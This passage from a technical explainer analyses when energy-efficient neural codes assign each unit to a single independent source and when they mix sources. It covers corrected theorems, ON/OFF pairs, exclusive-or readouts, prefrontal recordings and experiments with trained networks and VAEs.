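What matters is the amount of overlap. For independent sources with variance σ² and a range from −a to a, and a cost on readout weights alone, F gives a simple rule. The optimal code is aligned exactly when the cosine between every pair of columns is smaller in magnitude than

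a²/(σ² + a²).

This is the same fraction by which the 45-degree code exceeded the aligned minimum, so the limit is again one half for two-valued sources, three quarters for evenly spread sources and close to 1 for sources that are rarely far from zero. Whittington and colleagues' intuition is therefore right for many non-orthogonal mixing matrices, but the strength of the weight cost is irrelevant.

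If we also penalise the input weights, λ matters, because rescaling the activity changes the input and readout weights in opposite directions. When λ is small, the best code has low activity and small input weights. The input weights then add almost nothing to the total penalty, and the problem becomes the same as the one with only a readout penalty. The limit for the corner sources therefore rises as λ falls, but stops at 0.5.

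### When the optimal units are unique

A separate question is whether every optimal code contains the same units, whether or not those units match the sources. If optimal codes can have different units, two animals could solve a task equally well with neurons that respond to quite different things.

For many of the problems that Dorrell, Latham and Whittington consider, the optimal dot products between population responses are unique. If z is one optimal code, any other optimal code with the same number of units is then Oz for some orthogonal matrix O. Their second theorem gives a condition under which the only orthogonal matrices that keep all activity nonnegative are those that reorder the units.

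The simplest version of the condition uses the round cone C again, with the activities of the units in place of the sources. If the cone spanned by the activities contains C, and touches its boundary only in the permitted places, then the only orthogonal matrices O that keep the activity nonnegative are reorderings. The theorem of Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami needs both factors to be scattered, but here one is enough, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the condition on the rows of O also applies to the columns of its inverse.

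The more general version replaces the round cone with a choice of ellipses. Each ellipse is centered on μ, the vector of the units' mean activities, and is defined by a positive definite matrix F whose diagonal entries are the squares of those means. Whatever F's off-diagonal entries, the ellipse just reaches zero activity for each unit. If the hull of the activities contains at least one such ellipse, and touches it only at points that are extreme along a unit's axis, only reorderings are possible.

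The proof is short. Let o be one row of O, which has length 1. Since o·z can't be negative at any data point, it can't be negative anywhere on an ellipse inside their hull. Its lowest value on the ellipse is o·μ − √(oᵀFo), so

(o·μ)² ≥ oᵀFo.

Because O is orthogonal, summing this inequality over all the rows gives ‖μ‖² on the left and the sum of the diagonal entries of F on the right, which is also ‖μ‖². The inequality must therefore be an equality for every row. The ellipse then touches the boundary of the permitted region in the direction of each row, which the second requirement allows only if the row picks out a single unit.

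In the running example, the activities of the copied code fill a square from 0 to 2. The ellipse can be a circle of radius 1 around the center, which touches each side at its midpoint, so the units are unique. Raising both biases by 0.5 increases the mean activity to 1.5, and every candidate ellipse then extends beyond the square. The code can now rotate by up to 11 degrees and keep the activity nonnegative. The energy penalty prevents these rotations by removing the extra bias.

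Dorrell, Latham and Whittington proved that their condition is sufficient and conjectured that it might also be necessary, but a two-unit example shows that it isn't. Suppose the population has three equally common activity patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5). Any orthogonal matrix that keeps the first two patterns nonnegative has no negative entries, so it can only reorder the units. The mean activity is (2, 2), and the ellipse has to touch the axes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) because the hull meets the axes nowhere else. This fixes the off-diagonal entry of F at 2. The ellipse then extends outside the hull, past the line between those two points, so the condition fails even though the units are unique up to reordering.

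The paper applies the condition to hypothetical place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Two place cells on a line satisfy the condition if their firing fields are far enough apart. If the fields are close enough to overlap, the cells don't satisfy it, and a rotation produces two different nonnegative tuning curves with the same dot products.

Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells that share the same spacing between firing locations. Two model grid cells from different modules pass the test unless the spatial frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. This agrees with the result for oscillating sources, where such multiples also reduced the energy needed for mixing. It is a possible reason for modules to have separate cells, as long as their frequencies avoid these ratios.

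A population may fail the test even if its main divisions are fixed. For example, if several cells jointly encode location, it might be possible to rotate their activities among themselves without making any negative. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington show that such cells still can't mix with cells for another variable if the two groups' activities are range-independent. Splitting each mixed unit in two then saves energy, as it did for location and direction, and leaves the dot products of the mean-subtracted activities unchanged.

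## Nonlinear codes and the corrected theorem

Almost every code in the proofs so far is affine and relies on constant biases, which use energy even at data points where a unit would have been positive anyway. A rectified unit avoids this energy use by outputting zero when its input is negative, while a partner unit carries the negative part. Whittington and colleagues published Theorem 2 in 2023 as covering rectified codes too, but that version is false for them.

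### The error in the proof

The 2023 statement of Theorem 2 required activity to be nonnegative and the readout to be linear and exact. Unlike Theorem 1, it didn't say how activity had to depend on the sources. The proof then worked backward from the data. It solved x = Wz + c for the activity with the pseudoinverse W⁺, which picks out the smallest pattern of activity that gives a particular readout:

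z = W⁺(x − c)

Since the data are a linear function of the sources, any z of this form is affine. But when there are more units than sources, many patterns of activity give the same readout. The full solution is

z = W⁺(x − c) + n(s),

where n(s) can be any pattern that the readout cancels, so that Wn(s) = 0. The proof left n(s) out. If activity could be negative, this would do no harm, because n(s) only adds to the energy. With nonnegative activity, however, n(s) can take the place of the bias and lift each data point by a different amount.

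Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error. The October 2026 correction added the affine assumption, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample to the original statement. The error did not affect Theorem 1 or the condition that Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved, because both already assumed an affine code.

### Two ON/OFF pairs

The counterexample uses the sources of the running example, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the signals

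u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

Four units carry these signals as two ON/OFF pairs. In each pair, the ON unit equals the signal when the signal is positive, and the OFF unit equals the signal's magnitude when the signal is negative. If s₁ is 0.8 and s₂ is −0.2, then u₁ is 0.42 and u₂ is −0.71, so the four activities are 0.42, 0, 0 and 0.71. Subtracting the OFF activity from the ON activity in each pair recovers u₁ and u₂, and rotating back recovers the sources. All eight readout weights are 1/√2 or −1/√2, so their squares sum to 4.

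Every unit is mixed because u₁ and u₂ both depend on both sources. Only one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the summed squared activity is u₁² + u₂², which equals s₁² + s₂² and averages 2/3. The best affine code with the same readout weights uses 4/3, twice as much.

In the u₁ pair, the readout uses the difference between the two units, which is u₁, and cancels their sum, which is |u₁|. An affine code has to replace |u₁| with a constant at least as large as its maximum, 1.41. The table compares the two ways of staying nonnegative, with squared readout weights of 4 throughout:

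| Rotation | Energy with constant biases | Energy with ON/OFF pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10° | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| 45° | 2.33 | 0.67 |

No nonnegative code, affine or not, can use less than 2/3 with these readout weights. Whittington and colleagues prove this using the difference in activity at opposite values of the sources, δ(s) = z(s) − z(−s).

1. Exact readout gives Wδ = 2s, so the dot product of δ with Wᵀs is 2‖s‖², which averages 4/3. The average of ‖Wᵀs‖² is a third of the summed squared weights, also 4/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of ‖δ‖² is then at least 4/3.
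2. Two nonnegative patterns cannot have a negative dot product, so ‖δ(s)‖² is at most ‖z(s)‖² + ‖z(−s)‖². Since s and −s are equally likely, each of these terms averages to the activity energy. Twice the energy is therefore at least 4/3.

The same steps work for any number of independent sources with distributions symmetric about zero. In the notation of Theorem 2, the least energy over all nonnegative codes is 2σ²k²d²/K, compared with (σ² + a²)k²d²/K for affine codes. The saving depends on how far the sources' extremes lie from typical values. It is zero for sources that are always at −a or a, because then σ² = a². It is half the affine energy for evenly spread sources, and approaches all of it for sources that are rarely far from zero. ON/OFF pairs can also encode Gaussian sources, for which no affine code can be nonnegative.

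### The return of rotational freedom

The last column of the table has the same value in every row. An ON/OFF pair's squared activity is the square of the signal it carries, and rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared signals. The squared readout weights are also 4 at every angle. At 0 degrees, the four units carry the positive and negative parts of s₁ and s₂, so all of them are aligned. For these sources, energy therefore no longer distinguishes aligned codes from mixed ones, so the counterexample doesn't show that the best nonlinear code mixes sources.

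Some optimal codes are not rotations. One has three ON/OFF pairs that carry the sources' projections onto directions 60 degrees apart. With suitably reduced activity, this code also uses 2/3 at squared readout weights of 4. At most one of the three pairs can be aligned.

This weakens one of the explanations in the 2023 paper. Whittington and colleagues observed aligned units in the last hidden layer of ReLU networks and reasoned that the theory applied directly because that layer's readout is linear. But a linear readout doesn't make the layer's activity an affine function of the sources. A ReLU layer can form ON/OFF pairs at any angle, since each unit only has to rectify a weighted sum.

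A population of mixed units may still keep the sources in separate subspaces. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) counts a network as modular if removing one subspace of its activity impairs one computation and spares another, even when the subspaces are rotated away from the units' axes. The 45-degree code is modular by this definition, although recordings of single units would show only mixed ones. With the units in the order ON, OFF, ON, OFF, the readout of s₁ uses the direction (1, −1, −1, 1) and the readout of s₂ uses (1, −1, 1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so removing one destroys the readout of its source without affecting the other.

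### When one channel is enough

The retina codes light and dark in separate ON and OFF cells, but the brain doesn't split every variable in this way. An old conjecture is that the choice depends on sparsity, meaning how often the variable is zero. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington confirmed it for a single variable. They minimized the activity energy plus a penalty on squared readout weights, over all nonnegative codes that allow exact linear readout. The best code has at most two kinds of response: units that are active above some split point, and units that are active below it. For a variable s that is never negative, the OFF units disappear when

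probability that s = 0 > (mean of s)² / (mean of s²).

To derive the threshold, we can start with a single unit that equals s and move the split point from zero up to a small value b. As in the earlier scaling argument, a unit's smallest total penalty is proportional to the square root of its mean squared activity. The ON unit now carries s − b, which lowers this square root by b times the mean of s, divided by the square root of the mean of s². But the code also needs an OFF unit, which has activity b whenever s is zero, so the square root of its mean squared activity is b times the square root of the probability that s is zero. Splitting lowers the total penalty only if the OFF unit adds less than the ON unit saves, and squaring both sides of that comparison gives the threshold.

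Suppose a source is zero some of the time and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Share of the time at zero | Best split point | Saving over a single channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 43% or more | no split | none |

The threshold depends on how the source's nonzero values are distributed. It is 50 per cent if the source has only one nonzero value and 33 per cent if its nonzero values follow an exponential distribution. Pehlevan and colleagues tested sources that are zero half the time and otherwise uniformly distributed, and these are sparse enough for a single channel.

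Sparsity also restores the disadvantage of rotation. Two independent sources of this kind can be copied directly, z = s, or encoded at 45 degrees. In the rotated code, the sum (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is never negative, so one unit can carry it, but the difference (s₂ − s₁)/√2 takes both signs and needs an ON/OFF pair. Both codes use the same activity energy, but the squared readout weights sum to 2 for the copied code and 3 for the rotated one. At the best overall scaling, the rotated code's total penalty is 22 per cent higher. If each unit can also be scaled separately, the gap narrows to 15 per cent for sources that are zero half the time.

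By Plumbley's theorem, any rotation of well-grounded sources that does more than reorder them makes some output negative, so a rotated code needs at least one extra unit. This comparison doesn't prove that the copied code is optimal, because other nonlinear codes for two sources may use less energy than either the copied or the rotated code, and the threshold applies only to one variable.

A penalty on incoming weights can have a similar effect even when the sources are dense. In the running example, ON/OFF pairs have twice the squared incoming weights of the copied code as well as twice the squared readout weights. If λ multiplies both kinds of weight, the penalties at the best overall scaling are as follows:

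| λ | Copied code with biases | ON/OFF pairs, any rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| 0.22 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 6.11 | 8.64 |

Above λ = 2/9, the aligned affine code has a lower objective value than ON/OFF pairs at any angle. This comparison, too, covers only particular codes and proves nothing about others, but it may explain why ReLU networks trained with weight penalties often learn aligned units, even though the theorem doesn't cover these networks.

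### Readouts that need mixed units

So far, a readout has only had to recover the sources themselves, but many decisions depend on a combination of sources. The standard example is the exclusive-or of two binary sources, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The task in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* has this structure, because the rewarded direction depends on whether a sample cue and a test cue match.

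A linear readout of aligned units cannot compute the exclusive-or. Any weighted sum of aligned units has the form f(s₁) + g(s₂), so its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The exclusive-or needs totals of 0 and 2. Adding a threshold to the readout doesn't help, because both values in one pair would have to lie above the threshold and both values in the other pair below it, so the totals would still differ. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary sources, a thresholded readout of aligned units can compute all but the exclusive-or and its opposite.

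Affine mixed units fail for the same reason, so at least one unit has to mix the sources nonlinearly. One unit that computes max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1) is enough, because it is active only when both sources are 1, and subtracting twice its activity from s₁ + s₂ gives the exclusive-or.

The energy theory can also determine the cheapest code for this task. Suppose linear readouts must report s₁, s₂ and whether the two match, each as −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The three reported values are then the three pairwise independent sources from the earlier example in which the sources are never all −1 and the best code is mixed. With λ = 1 and a penalty on readout weights only, the lowest totals for three kinds of population are:

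| Units | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| One for each source, one for "both are 1" | 12.00 |
| One for each source, one for "they match" | 8.49 |
| One for each of the four combinations | 6.93 |

The theorem for categories shows that no nonnegative code has a total below 6.93. In the code with the lowest total, no unit represents a source on its own. Once a readout needs the exclusive-or as much as the sources, mixed units use less energy than aligned ones.

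This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of giving every combination its own unit. Ten binary sources would need 1,024 units. With two binary sources, a readout that has learned s₁ from three of the four combinations has learned nothing about the unit for the fourth, whereas a readout from an aligned unit would work for the fourth immediately. Whittington and colleagues suggest that animals overtrained on a few types of trial may solve a task by recognizing the trial type, and that aligned codes are more useful when an animal faces new combinations.

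### Evidence for nonlinear mixing

The best-known case for nonlinear mixed units comes from the prefrontal cortex. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and either a recognition test or a recall test followed, which makes 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables in ways that no sum of separate responses to each variable could explain.

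Rigotti and colleagues then asked how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn, and used the answer to estimate the dimensionality of the activity, the number of independent directions in which the conditions differ. During the delay after the second object, dimensionality reached the maximum of 24, whereas simulated neurons that each responded to one variable gave less than 8. The researchers reached 24 only by adding artificial neurons, which they made by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses. Dimensionality fell on trials in which the monkeys made recall errors, and differences in firing rate or variability didn't account for the fall. This links the mixed code to performance but doesn't show that the monkeys needed it, because a lapse of attention could affect both the code and recall.

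These neurons don't match the optimal code in the exclusive-or calculation, which has one unit per combination. Rigotti and colleagues found that cells responding to just one of the 24 conditions could not explain the high dimensionality. Most of the activity was dense, with each neuron responding in many conditions. A need for nonlinear readouts can therefore explain why prefrontal neurons mix variables, but minimizing squared activity and readout weights doesn't explain how they mix them.

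Nonlinear mixing is common outside the prefrontal cortex too. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* analysed neurons in the visual area V2, all of which responded to interactions among three stimulus features. Whittington and colleagues note that Kenyon cells in the fruit fly combine their inputs almost at random and expand the inputs' dimensionality about tenfold. Such expansions let a linear readout perform nonlinear operations on the original variables.

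However, the brain may not need to mix variables before the readout. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* points out that a nonlinear readout could compute the exclusive-or from cells that each carry one cue, and that the brain has mechanisms that could do this. *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* adds that people who can put an exclusive-or task into words can split it into two simpler tasks and solve them one after the other. Success at such a task is therefore weak evidence for nonlinear mixed units.

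Mixed units may also have advantages unrelated to the exclusive-or. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) showed in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that nonlinear mixing can make a population's code more reliable when its neurons are noisy. The energy theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes exact readout from noiseless units. In *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), ReLU networks develop mixed units when they learn a task whose correct output depends nonlinearly on context, because reusing units for several contexts speeds up learning.

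Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues describe flexible nonlinear classification as the predominant theory of mixed selectivity and propose their range condition as another possible origin. The two explanations predict different kinds of mixing. A missing corner can make an affine mixture such as s₁ + s₂ worthwhile, while the exclusive-or requires a nonlinear one. Distinguishing linear from nonlinear mixing of two binary variables takes data from all four combinations of their values, because if one combination never occurs, an affine function can fit any responses to the other three exactly.

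## Other activity costs and tolerance of error

Most of the theorems so far penalise squared activity, mainly for mathematical convenience, and require an exact readout, which neither brains nor trained networks achieve. Alignment still holds under most other activity costs if the sources are range-independent. Allowing readout errors has a larger effect, because a code then doesn't have to represent rare combinations of source values accurately.

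### Raising activity to other powers

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues extend the result for range-independent sources to costs that average zᵖ, for any power p above 1. At every data point, a mixed unit's activity is still the sum of the activities of the aligned units that could replace it. For nonnegative numbers x and y,

(x + y)ᵖ ≥ xᵖ + yᵖ,

because the curve xᵖ is convex and starts at zero. When p is above 1, the two sides are equal only if x or y is zero. Splitting the mixed unit therefore lowers the activity cost, and by the earlier argument it cannot raise the weight cost.

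The table compares the copied code from the running example with the same code rotated by 45 degrees. In the last two columns there is no bias, so activity can be negative and the cost applies to its absolute value.

| Power p | Nonnegative, aligned | Nonnegative, 45° | Signed, aligned | Signed, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 2.26 | 3.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
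| 3 | 4.00 | 8.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With nonnegative activity, the aligned code uses less energy whatever exponent is applied to activity. If activity can also be negative, the two codes use equal energy only when the exponent is 2, and the code that uses less energy below 2 uses more above it.

The published proof also assumes that a unit should rise with its source if the source's lowest value is nearer to its mean than its highest value is. This is correct when energy use is measured by squared activity, but not for every power of activity. For example, if a source equals −1 in 10 per cent of the data, −1/3 in 60 per cent and 1 in the remaining 30 per cent, rising and falling units have the same mean squared activity, but the mean cubed activity is 2.58 for the rising unit and 2.22 for the falling one. The proof doesn't need this assumption, because a mixed unit can be split without changing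 the sign of any weight.

Powers above 2 raise a more serious problem. Four half-strength copies of a unit have the same total squared activity as the original but only a quarter of the fourth-power cost, so the best code spreads each source over as many units as it can. Splitting a mixed unit then requires a spare unit, which may not exist. For example, suppose two independent sources each equal 1 in 1 per cent of the data and 0 otherwise, and the code has three units, a fourth-power cost and a penalty on readout weights. The best aligned code gives two units to one source and one to the other. Giving each source its own unit and having both share the third lowers the total by about 0.6 per cent, even though the sources are range-independent. This problem cannot arise for powers between 1 and 2, because merging the copies of a source never raises the cost, so one unit per source is enough.

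### Summed activity

At p = 1 the inequality becomes an equality, so a mixed unit has the same activity cost as the aligned units that replace it. Mixed codes with perpendicular encodings are still worse than aligned ones, as a short derivation shows. The derivation is not in the paper by Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, who note that such mixed codes might be as good as aligned ones at p = 1.

Suppose the sources have mean zero and range from −a to a. A unit's average activity is its bias, which for range-independent sources is a Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|. Adding up all the units gives

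summed activity = a Σⱼ Σᵢ |Mᵢⱼ|.

The inner sum adds the absolute values of the entries of uⱼ, the encoding of source j. If the length of uⱼ is fixed, this sum is smallest when uⱼ has a single nonzero entry, so each source should drive exactly one unit. Different sources should also drive different units, because the readout weights are smallest when the encodings are perpendicular, and two encodings with one nonzero entry each are perpendicular only if they use different units. Whatever the encoding strengths, a code therefore minimises both costs if and only if each source has its own unit.

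The two mixed units in the 45-degree code have a summed activity of 2.83. Splitting them into four aligned units, two for each source, leaves the total unchanged. Merging each pair into one unit of the same encoding strength then lowers the total to 2. Summed activity is therefore a stricter criterion than squared activity, which stays the same however many units share a source.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington use a modified version of this cost. They add up each unit's activity over the dataset, square each total, and add the squares across units. The problem stays convex because the cost is a linear function of the dot products between population responses. For an affine code, the cost penalises the squared biases and ignores the variances. Repeating the earlier proof with this cost gives the same inequality without its covariance term, so correlations between the sources no longer matter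 unless they change the range. For the two-valued sources with a correlation of 0.9, the lowest-cost even mixture now has twice the cost of the aligned pair, instead of 5 per cent more.

### Missing corners under other costs

The exact range condition depends more heavily on the activity cost being squared. Its proof adds a faint unit with weights εw. The unit's squared activity and the saving it allows elsewhere are both proportional to ε², so which is larger depends on the data. If activity is instead raised to a power p below 2, the cost is proportional to εᵖ, which always exceeds the saving when ε is small enough. Adding a faint mixed unit then never lowers the total cost, even if a corner is missing.

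In the three-corner example, adding a unit for s₁ + s₂ lowered the total under a squared cost. When the cost is summed activity instead, every code of that three-unit form has a higher total than the aligned code. If every spike uses the same amount of energy, a population could therefore keep its units aligned on data that would lead to mixed units under a squared cost.

Penalizing summed activity still allows some mixing, because the code can also add a little of another signal to an existing unit. With the earlier signals cos t and cos 2t, changing the first unit from cos t to cos t + 0.2 cos 2t lowers its bias from 1 to 0.8 and barely changes the readout weights. The total of summed activity and readout penalty falls by about 6 per cent.

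### Sparsity without nonnegativity

Machine learning often uses a penalty on absolute activity to make codes sparse, meaning that most units are silent or nearly silent most of the time. Whittington and colleagues concluded that sparsity does not promote disentanglement. They tested it because a ReLU also silences units, so sparsity, rather than nonnegativity, could explain why the units of a ReLU network align. They trained a network with one hidden layer on mixtures of six uniformly distributed sources and varied the strength of the activity penalty. No strength they tried aligned the units, and neither did sparsity penalties on the weights.

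They explain this geometrically. With two units, the activity patterns that have the same summed absolute activity form a diamond with its corners on the axes. Two uniform sources fill a square, which fits into the diamond best when turned by 45 degrees. This matches the signed columns of the table, where at p = 1 the summed absolute activity is 1 for the aligned code and 0.94 for the 45-degree code.

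But this result depends on the sources being uniform. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. For two independent Laplace sources of scale 1, the average absolute activity totals 2 in the aligned code and 2.12 in the 45-degree code, so the same penalty favors alignment. In the diamond picture, the lines of equal probability for two such sources are diamonds with their corners on the axes, so they fit without rotation.

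With an absolute-value penalty on signed activity, the effect of mixing sources depends on the ratio of the average absolute value to the standard deviation. This ratio is 0.87 for a uniform distribution, 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.71 for a Laplace distribution. Rotation preserves the total variance, but mixing independent sources makes a unit's activity more Gaussian, so it lowers the absolute activity for uniform sources and raises it for Laplace sources. The penalty therefore relies on the shape of the distribution, as ordinary independent component analysis does, and cannot separate Gaussian sources. The largest reduction from mixing uniform sources is also small, approaching 8 per cent as a unit mixes more of them.

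When activity cannot fall below zero, its absolute value equals the activity itself, so the penalty becomes the summed activity of the previous derivation. For uniform sources, the aligned code then has the lower penalty. Whittington and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right for signed codes of uniform sources, but too broad as a statement about sparsity. Another exception is their own simulation with categories, in which a sparsity penalty did separate the units. To tell whether sparsity or nonnegativity explains alignment in a trained network, an experimenter should use uniform sources, for which the two favor different codes, rather than long-tailed sources, for which both favor alignment.

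### Ignoring a rare corner

With exact reconstruction, a rare combination of source values matters as much as a common one. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues found this surprising and tested what happens when errors are allowed. Their dataset had four points at the corners of a square, one with a probability of 1 per cent and the others 33 per cent each. All four corners occur, so the exact theory predicts aligned units. When they numerically optimized a code with a strong penalty on reconstruction error, it reproduced all four points and its units were aligned. With a weaker penalty, the code reconstructed the points with some error and its units became mixed.

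A rectified unit can provide such a trade. Suppose the rare corner is (−1, −1), and a unit carries s₁ + s₂ when the sum is positive and is silent otherwise. Its activity is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, so its energy is 1.32, compared with 2.72 for the aligned units 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂. A linear readout can treat the unit's activity as the exact sum and be right 99 per cent of the time. It makes an error only at the rare corner, where the sum is −2 but the unit is silent.

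We can calculate how much of this unit is worth adding to the aligned pair. Let the readout be exact at the three common corners, set the penalty on squared readout weights to 1, and vary the penalty on the average squared error:

| Error penalty | Share of each source's squared encoding strength in the mixed unit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 10 | 23% |

The rare corner contributes its squared error times its probability to the average error, so making the corner ten times rarer has almost the same effect as making the error penalty ten times weaker. A corner must therefore be frequent enough, not just possible, to keep the units close to alignment. Its probability times the error penalty must be large compared with what mixing would save.

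In codes of this form, giving a mixed unit a small enough share lowers the total loss at any finite error penalty, because the saving grows in proportion to that share while the error grows in proportion to its square. Alignment is therefore a matter of degree, and an experimenter may find units that look aligned but also weakly encode a second source.

### Errors in an affine code

The appendix of Dorrell, Latham and Whittington includes a theorem on imperfect reconstruction by units that cannot rectify. The network is affine and its activity must be nonnegative at every data point, so each unit's bias must be large enough to keep its activity nonnegative even at the rarest corner. The loss is the average squared reconstruction error, plus α times the activity energy and β times the squared weights of both layers.

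The ellipse test still decides whether the optimal code is aligned. Rare points remain in the convex hull at full strength, and the tolerance for error changes the ellipse instead. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the sources, the matrix that defines the ellipse is

F = (β/α)(H AᵀA H − (AᵀA)⁻¹) − Σ, where H = (βΣ⁻¹ + D²)⁻¹.

The diagonal matrix D holds the encoding strengths of the best aligned code, which now have to be found numerically. As both penalties shrink in a fixed ratio, H approaches D⁻² and the condition approaches the exact one.

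Frequency enters through Σ⁻¹, which is large in directions where the sources vary little. Two strongly correlated sources seldom differ, so a code that represents their difference poorly makes only a small average error. It can save on weights by representing mainly their sum, and a unit for s₁ + s₂ does this well. For two sources of −1 or 1 that reach the network unmixed, with equal penalties α = β, the formula gives the point at which alignment fails:

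| Correlation | Share of data in which the sources differ | Penalty above which the best code is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.0055 |

With exact reconstruction, all three datasets would give aligned units at any penalty, because all four corners occur. Once errors are allowed, the highest penalty that preserves alignment is roughly proportional to how often the sources differ. Uncorrelated sources of this kind stay aligned until the penalty is so high that the best code is silent. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington confirmed the effect of the penalties numerically on a single dataset, where a weakly regularised network learned aligned units and a more strongly regularised one learned mixed units.

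For the four-corner dataset with its 1 per cent corner, the same formula predicts aligned units up to a penalty of about 0.34. Above that, the affine code mixes the sources as a difference, because s₁ − s₂ varies more in these data than s₁ + s₂, whereas the rectified unit mixed them as a sum. The sign of the mixing could therefore be used to tell whether a population saves energy by ignoring a rare event or by representing a low-variance direction less accurately.

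## Experiments with trained networks

The theorems identify the codes that use the least energy, but they do not show that training finds them. Researchers can test whether it does in artificial networks, where they choose the sources and can retrain with one constraint removed.

### Removing one constraint at a time

Whittington and colleagues started with a network close to the one in their theorem. They drew six independent sources uniformly between 0 and 1 and fed the network an orthogonal mixture of them. They trained it to produce six other mixtures of the same sources, with randomly drawn weights. The network had one hidden layer of 188 linear units. They generated 200,000 samples and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, drawing new mixtures each time. They did not give the network the number of sources.

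Linear units can have negative activity, so the researchers added a penalty proportional to any activity below zero. The loss also included the output error, the squared activity and the squared weights of both layers. Linear units cannot form ON/OFF pairs, so the affine assumption of the corrected theorem held in this network.

To score alignment, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about a source. They divided each active unit's information about its best source by the sum of its information about each source. They averaged this ratio over the active units and rescaled it to get the mutual information ratio (MIR), which is 1 if every unit carries information about only one source and 0 if every unit is equally informative about all of them. With six sources, the MIR is 0.88 if 90 per cent of each unit's summed information is about its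 best source, and 0.4 if half is.

A more common measure, the mutual information gap (MIG), compares units instead of sources. For each source, it takes the difference between the most informative unit and the runner-up, so it is high only if a single unit carries the source. Here are the two scores for some noiseless codes of two independent sources:

| Code | MIR | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| One unit copies each source | 1 | 1 |
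| Four weaker copies of each of those units | 1 | 0 |
| ON/OFF pairs aligned with the sources | 1 | 0 |
| ON/OFF pairs rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 |

MIR therefore detects mixing, but it cannot distinguish an affine code from aligned ON/OFF pairs.

Only the networks with all the constraints learned aligned units. When nonnegativity, the activity penalty or the weight penalty was missing, the units mixed the sources. The paper plots the scores without listing them, but its plots of information between single units and sources run up to 2.25 for the fully constrained network and 0.6 for an unconstrained one.

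The linear theory predicts all three failures. In the network without a weight penalty, activity can shrink while the readout weights grow, until the energy difference between aligned and mixed codes is too small to matter.

The theorem does not quite cover this network, however, because the random output weights do not have perpendicular columns. Two random columns with six entries typically have a cosine of about 0.41. Adding the cost of the input weights to the earlier rule for overlapping columns gives a limit of

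a²/(σ² + a² + λ),

where λ is the weight penalty divided by the activity penalty. If the penalties have the strengths listed in the paper, λ is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.58. Roughly one pair of columns in six exceeds it, so the best code should be slightly mixed in most runs. The networks nevertheless came close to alignment. This is not surprising, since mixing saves only a few per cent when the overlap is just beyond the limit.

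### Deeper networks

Whittington and colleagues next trained networks with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 ReLU units, applying the same penalties to every layer. On the original data, units aligned in all five layers. When the researchers cubed every input channel but left the target outputs unchanged, the early layers mixed the sources and only the later layers aligned.

The early layers could hardly have separated the sources, because each cubed channel is a nonlinear function of several sources and the network has to undo the cubing first. The researchers conjectured that the penalties make each layer as linearly related to the sources as its computation allows, and that units align once the relation is close to linear. The order in which alignment appears fits this conjecture, but the ON/OFF counterexample shows that the penalties do not guarantee a linear relation.

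The autoencoders were trained only to reproduce their input. In the linear version, the input was a random mixture of the six sources in 50 channels, and the hidden layer had ten units. In the nonlinear version, a random ReLU network with 28 hidden units turned the sources into 50 channels, and the autoencoder had three layers on each side of its ten-unit code. Both versions learned aligned units only when all the constraints were in place.

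The nonlinear result is more surprising, because no method can recover independent sources from arbitrary nonlinear mixtures without further assumptions. The result must therefore have depended on some property of these data as well as on the constraints. The mixing may have been mild, since a small random ReLU network is linear over each region of its input. The experiments show that ordinary training can reach aligned codes when the sources are few, known and independent, but not that the theorem explains why this happens in nonlinear networks.

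### Images

For images, Whittington and colleagues used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which represent each image by a probability distribution over hidden values. A VAE's loss includes a term that keeps this distribution close to a standard normal distribution. This term already penalises squared means, so they left out the separate activity penalty. They applied a ReLU to the means and penalised the weights in the decoder's fully connected layers.

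They trained these networks on Shapes3D, whose images of coloured objects in a room vary in six factors, and on dSprites, whose images of simple flat shapes vary in five. Both datasets contain every combination of their factors' values, so the factors are range-independent. They compared the networks with the β-VAE, a standard method that multiplies the normal-distribution term by a factor β to encourage independent hidden units.

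The constrained networks' MIG rose with the strength of the weight penalty on both datasets and was generally higher than that of any β-VAE tested. The β-VAEs with the highest scores on dSprites also reconstructed the images poorly, because they had stopped using some of their hidden dimensions. The constrained networks combined high scores with good reconstruction, although one high-scoring network on dSprites had also stopped using a dimension.

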